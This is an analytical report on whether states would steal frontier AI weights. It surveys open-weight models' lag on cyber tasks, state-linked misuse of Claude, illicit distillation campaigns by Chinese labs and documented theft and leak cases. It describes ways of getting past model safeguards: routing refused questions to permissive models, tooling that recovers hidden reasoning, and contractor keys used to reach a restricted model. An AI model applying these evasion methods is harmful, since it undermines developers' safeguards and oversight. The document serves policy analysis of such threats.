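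The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
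| AISI | Cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Microsoft | Directing a complex attack, 2026 | 7 months |

AISI based its estimate on specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A model that does well in these tests may do worse against a real organisation whose staff watch for intruders. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for general ability, finding GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

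The true gap could be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, as on public ones. Applying that ratio to Epoch's figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. But the analysis also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form. A state that ran the model properly on its own hardware would not have that problem.

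A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. One test used 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while Kimi K3 could not reach the hardest levels. However, it helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

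The lag also limits how long a stolen model stays ahead of what anyone can download:

months of advantage = lag of open models − months between the model's release and the thief's first use of it

If a thief needs three months after release to steal a model and get it running, a lag of four to seven months leaves an advantage of one to four months, and a lag of eight months leaves five. The advantage would be longer if the thief stole the model before its release, or stole one that the developer keeps from most customers. But for ordinary releases, a state would be risking a difficult operation for a lead that might last less than six months.

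Even a short lead could matter in the search for unknown flaws, because defenders can use the newest closed models to find and fix the same flaws first. A unit whose models are always several months behind would tend to find flaws that others have already fixed.

### Self-hosted models beside hosted ones

Some users with military or intelligence connections combine the two. GTG-17002 is a China-based defence researcher whom Anthropic links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for suppressing air defences and for electronic warfare, which involves detecting, jamming and deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. The software ranked targets and planned which aircraft should jam them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan,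 including a command bunker and air bases.

Alongside Claude, GTG-17002 ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to it. Anthropic does not name the model or explain the arrangement. The researcher plausibly wanted the best available coding model to build the software, but a private model to work with it afterwards. The researcher lost access to Claude when Anthropic banned the accounts, but nothing Anthropic describes suggests that the ban affected the self-hosted model.

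In a similar case in Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to write most of a surveillance platform covering the country's three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs entirely on local machines, where local models write intelligence files on the owners of phone numbers. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform.

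These cases show that a user can need a frontier model for a few months of development and then manage without it. Such a user would gain little from having the weights permanently once the software was finished, unless the software needed frequent changes. Neither user was running a hacking operation, so the cases don't show how intrusion teams divide their work.

### Chinese models that turned out to be Claude

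A state-linked user who wants to stay off American servers can also rent a Chinese model, but their requests may still reach an American company. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers, partly to train their own models. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed Claude's replies to users who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

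One of these users, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded records about a single person from a surveillance camera archive and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from an IT operator handling data for a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and these included working credentials for a Russian government database. It also forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police.

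Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's customers probably did not know, and says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic's account comes from its own logs, and both companies are its competitors, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

If the account is right, these users had chosen Chinese models and ended up in an American company's records anyway, so their presence there isn't evidence of demand for Claude. Someone counting state-linked users from those records could easily mistake them for customers who had made an effort to reach Claude.

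The episode also gives governments a practical reason to distrust rented models from any country. A Chinese military office that learned of it might insist on running models on its own machines. It could do that with a downloaded copy of Kimi or DeepSeek, so the episode increases demand for self-hosting much more than demand for stolen weights.

### Are the substitutes good enough?

These cases support two opposite readings. One is that state-linked actors don't need to steal weights, because they can return within days of a ban or download an unrestricted model. The other is that open-weight models aren't good enough for them, because they keep returning to Claude and Gemini through false identities and pooled accounts.

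The second reading is right that users see some advantage in the closed models. Chinese state security offices used Claude to write daily briefings in Chinese about dissidents abroad, and one office turned its method into a manual. Chinese models could surely have done this work, but the staff got around Anthropic's ban on use from China so they could use Claude. Habit may be part of the reason, as with the Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT.

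But persistence shows only that the advantage is worth the price of getting back in:

value of frontier access − value of the best open model ≥ cost of regaining access

Suppose a new account costs a hacking unit $100 a month, including the trouble of setting it up. If the unit keeps paying, Claude is worth at least $100 a month more to it than a free model. The figure could be $101 or $10 million. While access is this cheap, the unit's persistence doesn't show whether it mildly prefers Claude or needs it enough to justify stealing the weights.

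A better test is what users do when a provider bans or refuses them. In three cases they settled for a model other than the best one, which favours the first reading. After its ban, the virology platform's developer built a system that sent biology questions to more permissive models, with an automatic test that failed if a question Claude would refuse reached Claude. A researcher outside the United States, whose work on bird flu was blocked by safeguards on Anthropic's better models, spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest. The suspected Chinese state campaign of June 2026 gave DeepSeek the jobs that Claude was likely to refuse.

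GTG-50020, a criminal group, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Nobody has published a case of a state-linked group making a similar effort to reach a better model. As with attempted theft, the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

The substitutes look weakest for difficult exploits. Kimi K3 will help write an exploit for a modern browser but can't complete the hardest stages. The leading American models get much further, but their developers are making them harder to use for attacks. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to models it considered less well protected. If a state team needed a browser exploit that those models couldn't produce either, it would gain little from opening another account or downloading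 another model.

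## Does copying a model through its API take the place of stealing its weights?

A group that wants Claude's abilities on its own machines can also try to copy them. It sends Claude a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means collecting outputs from another developer's model on a large scale against that developer's terms, usually through false accounts.

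The finished copy is self-hosted, so distillation could meet some of the demand that might otherwise lead to theft. How much demand it meets depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

A developer copying a model through its API starts by collecting prompts that require the ability it wants to copy, such as buggy programs to fix or tasks that need several tools. It can write these prompts itself or reuse its own customers' questions, as Anthropic says the Chinese company Xiaomi did with those from users of its MiMo models.

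The copier then sends the inputs to the teacher and records the answers. It also wants the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, because this shows the student a method as well as a result. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training. Copiers have looked for ways to recover the full reasoning. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

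Finally, the copier trains the student on the inputs and answers. For each token in an answer, the training program measures how unlikely the student thought the teacher's choice was:

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives that token a probability of 20 per cent, the loss is about 1.6, and at 80 per cent it is about 0.2. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and after enough examples the student responds to similar inputs much as the teacher would.

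A developer copying a model through its API can have it grade answers as well as write them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use these grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Copying a model through its API gives the copier a model it owns, without the original's safeguards. The new model refuses requests only if the copier trains it to. But it doesn't fully reproduce the original, because it is trained only on responses to the prompts the copier thought to send, and those responses normally show only the words the original produced. Someone with the weights could also see the probability of every word the original might have produced instead.

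A copy can also look better than it is. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones, so public scores may overstate how closely they match.

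### The campaigns that Anthropic has counted

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals where it gave dates.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
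|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | No dates given | Not stated |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | No dates given | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | No dates given | Not stated |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba (Senate letter) | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 |
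| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not stated |

These totals are a poor measure of how much each company learned. Some exchanges supplied answers for training, while others were used to grade answers, clean up transcripts or respond to customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded. A few thousand well-chosen exchanges could improve a student model more than a million routine ones.

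The table also leaves out copying that needs no account with Anthropic. SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts from outside vendors, which got them from services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges with those models.

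These counts also come only from Anthropic's own logs, but Anthropic gave some specific evidence for its attributions. It traced some early accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published plans. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February letter to the US House of Representatives, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). OpenAI wrote that most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

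### Why Alibaba has two totals

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) took the lower Alibaba figure from a letter dated 10 June that Anthropic sent to two US senators. The September figure is more than five times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures' periods overlap only from 1 May to 5 June, so both could be right.

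If the 28.8 million exchanges in the letter were spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million of them fell within the 36 days of overlap. That leaves 128 million of the September total for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.3 million a day, which is about three and a half times the earlier rate. This is possible, because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but Alibaba would have had to stay fairly close to that peak for eight weeks.

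Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. It later said that Alibaba used two pools of accounts, moving to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning traffic to one company takes some judgement. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, because the letter mentions almost 25,000 while the September report gives nearly 5,000 for the first pool and more than 3,500 in use at the peak. Either the accounts became much busier or Anthropic counted them differently.

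### Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking ability

Most of the campaigns targeted programming, reasoning and tool use. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, also targeted cyber ability directly, which makes its case the most relevant to hackers.

Zhipu's general campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. Over ten days in June, roughly 770,000 exchanges passed through a system that used Claude to clean up reasoning Zhipu had already captured. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same ten days, most of them for this cleaning. Zhipu also used Claude to judge other models' answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. It was therefore using Claude for some of its research staff's work as well as using it as a teacher model.

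The cyber campaign came later, before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model. Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. These challenges suit training because a program can check whether the player found the text. Zhipu then used another American company's top model to solve the challenges so that its own model could learn from the solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded that model's answers.

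Anthropic says Zhipu chose these two models for their weaker safeguards only after Fable's safeguards had degraded its attempts to copy Fable. Fable's better protection thus led Zhipu to target other models but did not end the campaign.

The case is good evidence that a Chinese developer wanted its model to be better at hacking, but weaker evidence about why. The motive may have been commercial, since companies sell models to security testers and high scores on cyber tests are good advertising. Anthropic doesn't report that a government agency asked for the work. It also doesn't report how many of Zhipu's exchanges concerned cyber tasks or how much GLM-5.3 improved as a result. AISI's published tests covered the previous version, GLM-5.2. Repeating them on GLM-5.3 would give some idea of the improvement, though not of how much came from distillation.

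If Zhipu publishes the weights of models trained on the copied solutions, as it did with GLM-5.2, any hacking unit can download them without having taken part in the copying.

### Can harmless answers teach dangerous skills?

Anthropic also says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". The company attributes this to the general reasoning the distilled model learns, which helps with nearly every task. It published no figures with the claim.

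Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a similar idea in chemistry. Several of the authors work at Anthropic. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless answers from a closed model, then tested them on hazardous tasks from the same broad field. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

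share of gap closed = (student after training − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

The best student closed about 39 per cent of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, the same student closed 71 per cent of that gap. Training on textbooks or on an open model's own answers helped little or made the results worse, so the gain seems to have come from the teacher.

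These results support the claim that harmless answers can improve dangerous abilities, but not the stronger claim that the subject of the answers hardly matters. In one comparison, training on the most closely related harmless subject closed about 34 per cent of the gap, while biology closed 17 per cent and another branch of chemistry 11 per cent. The students learned more than the teacher's style, but little of what they learned from distant subjects carried over.

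The experiment differs from the Chinese campaigns in ways that could make the transfer larger or smaller. Its main training sets had about 5,000 examples, while Anthropic counted some 30,000 times as many exchanges for Alibaba. The Chinese labs also sought full reasoning, which may transfer better than finished answers. Hacking may also differ from chemistry, because writing exploits is close to ordinary programming. A student model that learns from Claude to debug large programs and run tools over many steps has already learned much of what an intrusion agent does. Transfer to hacking therefore seems likely, but we can't tell from these results how large it is.

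### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on the campaigns. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

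The advisory extends the evidence beyond Anthropic's customers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' claims about each company, including that MiniMax copied from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model and that StepFun organised its access around shared pools of employees' accounts. Some of the claims overlap with what Anthropic had already published, such as the claim that MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies also refer to industry disclosures, so their advisory is only partly independent confirmation.

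The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report describes only Zhipu targeting Fable. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic left out. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of the copied data, though SecureWorld points out that they offer no independent accounting. Several of the teacher models they list, such as GPT-5, came out after the original V3, so they could have helped only with later versions.

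The agencies write in the advisory that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This awareness is an inference, and according to SecureWorld, the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry said they had no basis in evidence or law and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry also accused American companies of abusing their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their terms, the state news agency Xinhua reported. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress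 Chinese AI companies.

This reply defends distillation in general more than it answers the specific claims about false accounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Some American companies agree with the ministry on the general point. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised collection of data, Caixin Global reported.

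### From Chinese companies to state hackers

The campaigns alone don't show that Chinese intelligence wants copies of American models, though the advisory could easily lead a reader to conclude that it does. The copiers are companies that sell AI services, and they mostly copied capabilities that sell, such as programming, agents and, in Alibaba's case, customer service. They would have had good commercial reasons to do this even if China had no hacking units.

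Government awareness of the copying does not by itself show that the government directed it. Officials could know because companies told them, they monitor the relay market, or they read Anthropic's February announcement. A government that knows may do nothing because it welcomes stronger domestic companies. Evidence of direction would be something like an order, a contract or state money for a particular campaign.

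Copied abilities could still reach the Chinese state. Just Security bases its case for US government action on the danger that they will flow into military and intelligence systems through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The NSA argues that better Chinese models improve China's military and cyberattack capabilities, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Hackers can also use such models directly, as Vapor Panda did when it ran its attacks largely with DeepSeek, whose developer Anthropic and the agencies both accuse of distillation.

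But a hacking unit benefits in this way without wanting a copy of Claude, or even knowing that its model learned from Claude. The counts in the table therefore measure what companies would do to catch up with their competitors, and are a poor measure of what a spy agency would do to get Claude's weights. High counts may even mean that the agency has less reason to steal the weights, since it gets part of Claude's ability from a domestic company at no extra cost.

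### Substitute for theft, or a sign of demand for it?

Distillation has advantages over theft. In Osmonbekov's (2026) summary of Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, distillation is a cheaper way to close the gap than stealing servers or smuggling chips. Copying a model this way takes accounts and patience rather than an agent inside a well-guarded company. It also carries less legal risk. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

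A company can also use a copy more openly than stolen weights. Alibaba can sell a Qwen model trained on Claude's outputs, whereas possessing Claude's weights would be evidence of a crime. It is also easier to keep up with new releases by copying than by stealing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

The opposite argument is that companies that open thousands of false accounts to get part of a model must badly want the whole model. Stolen weights would also be excellent for training another model, because the thief could see all of the original model's reasoning and every word's probability, and could ask as many questions as the thief's hardware allowed. Anthropic's measures to hide Claude's reasoning increase this advantage, because they reduce what a copier learns from the API but would not stop someone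 who held the weights from seeing the reasoning.

Running that teacher would be expensive, though. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day averages about 35 a second. Anthropic now provides the hardware for this. A thief would have to provide it himself, and Chinese companies have limited access to the best chips. Training the student in distillation also takes advanced chips, as Anthropic points out, but a thief would need more of them to run the teacher.

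When providers blocked them from copying a model, Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts and Zhipu settled for copying models it considered less well protected. Neither is known to have tried to steal weights instead, which gives some support to the argument that copying takes the place of theft. But both could still use another model or account, so we can't infer what they would do if every API were closed to them.

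That situation may be a long way off. The agencies want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information about copiers, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plan to counter distillation will frighten China's AI labs.

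Models that a developer never puts on general sale are a better test, because outsiders can't query them to distil them. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which is not open to the public. It told the senators in June that copying its other models would still help China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner, but a model distilled from Opus learns only what Opus can do. If the hacking abilities a state wants exist only in a restricted model, distillation is a much weaker substitute for stealing the weights.

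Even then, a company that lost access to the model it was copying would not necessarily try to steal the weights. Any large technology firm can create false accounts, but that does not mean it can break into a well-guarded developer. The company could instead buy old transcripts, learn from rival open-weight models or spend more on its own research. Blocked distillation would lead to an attempt on the weights only if an intelligence service decided that the company's problem was worth solving.

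## Have states tried to steal weights, and how have they treated other countries' hacking tools?

No published account shows a state's hackers or spies stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The organisations best placed to notice an attempt have said little on the subject, and some of their statements are narrower than they first appear.

### Google's statements of February and May 2026

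In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that during 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups and propaganda operators it tracks. This finding covers only one year and leaves out criminals, employees who steal, and state hackers Google has not yet identified. Google also presumably knows much more about its own network than about those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

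Google does not define "direct attack", but the term seems to mean breaking into a company, because the same passage contrasts traditional break-ins with distillation, which needs only API access. If so, stealing weights would count as a direct attack, and Google's statement is some evidence that state groups were not trying it in 2025. The copying attempts Google did see came from companies and researchers. In one, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English.

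The May statement has less to do with weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", while the software that connects them to other systems can be vulnerable. It added that attackers had not found a breakthrough way to bypass the models' "core security logic". This could mean only that attackers had trouble making the models misbehave. The report does not mention weights, and a model can resist manipulation even if its developer stores its weights carelessly.

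The attacks behind the May statement targeted the connecting software. People distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and the criminal group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM. Google warns that attackers who enter through such software may try to move into the victim's wider network. At an AI developer, that could bring them closer to the weights, but Google does not report any case of this.

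Neither statement describes late 2026. By September, Google had seen Chinese actors target proprietary AI research and models, although it did not say whether they were after weights.

### Representative Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access the companies' weights, and for details of how the companies protect them. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click.

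Alper notes many reports of Chinese companies distilling American models but few known cases of stolen weights. That comparison reflects only public information, and Khanna was writing to people who would know more. His request covers failed attempts too, which a question about stolen weights alone would miss.

The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no company seems to have published a reply since. Khanna belongs to the minority party and can't issue a subpoena on his own, so the companies can decline to answer or answer in private. A list of attempted thefts with dates and suspected culprits would be far better evidence of demand than anything in the reports on misuse.

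### Official warnings

Intelligence agencies have told developers to guard their weights, but their most prominent warning about China concerns distillation. In April 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to keep weights in an isolated, tightly restricted part of the network and to use hardware protection where possible. The guidance treats theft as a risk and does not report any cases of it.

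The joint advisory of September 2026 accuses named Chinese companies of copying models through their APIs, not of stealing weights. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists three immediate steps the agencies recommend. All three deal with people who query a model, and they would do little to stop an intruder from copying its weights.

Congress has sometimes treated theft and distillation as one problem. The Washington Times (2025) reported in May that the House Judiciary Committee was studying how to stop espionage against AI companies, including theft of weights. Darrell Issa, a Republican member, gave DeepSeek as an example. A House investigation had concluded the month before that DeepSeek's staff had infiltrated American models and broken the companies' terms of service, which China denied. A customer can break terms of service without stealing weights,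 so the example does not show that anyone had stolen them.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". None of the findings' headings mentions stolen weights, and the recommendation on penalties concerns "illicit extraction". The report has a classified annex, so the investigators may know more than the public findings show.

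American officials would have reason to publicise a proven Chinese theft of weights, since it would support the case for export controls and sanctions, but also reason to keep it secret, because an announcement could reveal how they found out. Their emphasis on distillation probably means that distillation is the larger problem they can prove in public. This emphasis is weaker evidence that nobody has attempted theft.

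### What thieves have taken from AI companies

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer was by Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but it did not include model weights.

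In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government asked for it. Prosecutors showed that Ding had founded an AI company in China while still working at Google. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The verdict therefore establishes that he meant to help the Chinese state, but not that an intelligence service sent him.

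Ding's case shows how much an insider can take without hacking. But he took text, and his method would not have worked for a terabyte file. The text would help someone build and run large AI systems, and China could use that knowledge with its own models.

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed new technology, the New York Times reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024). He took details of how the company designed its systems but did not reach the systems on which it built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in from the Times article more than a year later.

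Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that in 2026 members of a private chat group gained access to a restricted Anthropic model on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had shared the model, apparently Mythos Preview, with only a small number of large firms because it feared that hackers would exploit it. The chat group's members guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming pattern and used accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. One member worked for a contractor himself.

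These users could send requests to the model, but they did not get its weights. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, and nothing connects them to a state. A state can't simply rent a restricted model, but if a group of enthusiasts got access through a contractor, an intelligence service probably could too. Its access would still depend on Anthropic not noticing.

### Fireworks AI and the unfinished models

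The clearest recent case of outsiders gaining access to weights involves Fireworks AI, a hosting company rather than a frontier developer, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that an intruder had used internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts. Later that month, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

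Fireworks AI said that its first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are passwords and keys to other systems. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the incomplete models as weights. They were probably customers' partly trained versions of open-weight models, since *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that one customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. An unfinished version of a model that anyone can download would be of little use to a state.

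No state seems to have been involved. Fireworks' investigators blamed a well-known criminal group for the first breach. Greig describes the second as the work of criminals too, though Claims Journal notes that Fireworks did not say who was responsible. 杨 says the attackers wanted tokens for using models, which they could resell through underground services. On this account, they came across weights while looking for access.

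Other attacks that autumn followed a similar pattern. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had announced incidents since the beginning of October. In several, the hackers looked for keys to AI models. Wiz tracked keys stolen from two of the companies and found that someone had tested them within 30 minutes of the theft. Four days later, one of the keys was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Wiz found no proof that one group was behind all the incidents.

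These thieves could turn access into money quickly. Google's Mandiant saw victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Greig. Weights are harder to sell because the buyer needs hardware to run them. A state might value weights differently, so the criminals' choices are weak evidence of what an intelligence service would take from the same machines.

Fireworks' first bulletin about the breach reported no evidence that the intruder had reached any models, Infobae notes, but about a month of investigation found otherwise. A developer that says soon after a break-in that its weights are safe may be honest but wrong.

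Two earlier leaks of weights involved people who already had permission to hold them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

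| Case | What outsiders got | Weights? | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on chips and supercomputer software | No | Meant to benefit China; no proof that China ordered it |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | No | None, in OpenAI's view |
| Meta's first Llama model, 2023 | A model shared with approved researchers | Yes | None known |
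| Older Mistral model, 2024 | A compressed copy given to a customer | Yes | None known |
| Restricted Anthropic model, 2026 | Use of the model | No | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Keys, billing records, datasets, unfinished models | Yes, from a few accounts | None reported; investigators blame criminals for the first breach |

Ding's case is the only one here with a proven connection to a state's interests, and he took no weights. In the three cases involving weights, the model was unfinished, old or already available to many researchers. All six cases show weaknesses that a state could exploit, particularly among contractors, customers and hosting companies, but none shows a state exploiting them to get a frontier model.

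### Captured and leaked hacking tools

There is little direct evidence, but states' use of each other's hacking tools offers a comparison. Governments spend a great deal on finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, and other governments have repeatedly reused the results. Most known examples involve tools that originated with the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a team widely believed to belong to the NSA.

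*Buckeye* (Symantec, 2019) found that the Chinese espionage group APT3, also known as Buckeye, had used versions of Equation Group tools since at least March 2016, more than a year before anyone published them. The group used its own exploit program to install a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor that gives an attacker lasting access to a Windows computer. Its targets included organisations in Hong Kong and Belgium.

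Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack. Buckeye's version differed from the one that later leaked, and Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had the larger software framework the Americans used to launch such tools. Someone who copied files from an American server would probably have got the framework too. Symantec thought it possible, but less well supported by the evidence, that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured Equation Group server or a disloyal insider.

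*The Story of Jian* (Check Point, 2021) similarly showed that APT31, a Chinese group, had copied an Equation Group exploit called EpMe. The copy, Jian, gave attackers full control of a Windows computer they had already entered. APT31 made it in 2014 and used it from at least 2015. Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw in March 2017, and investigators at first credited the exploit to APT31.

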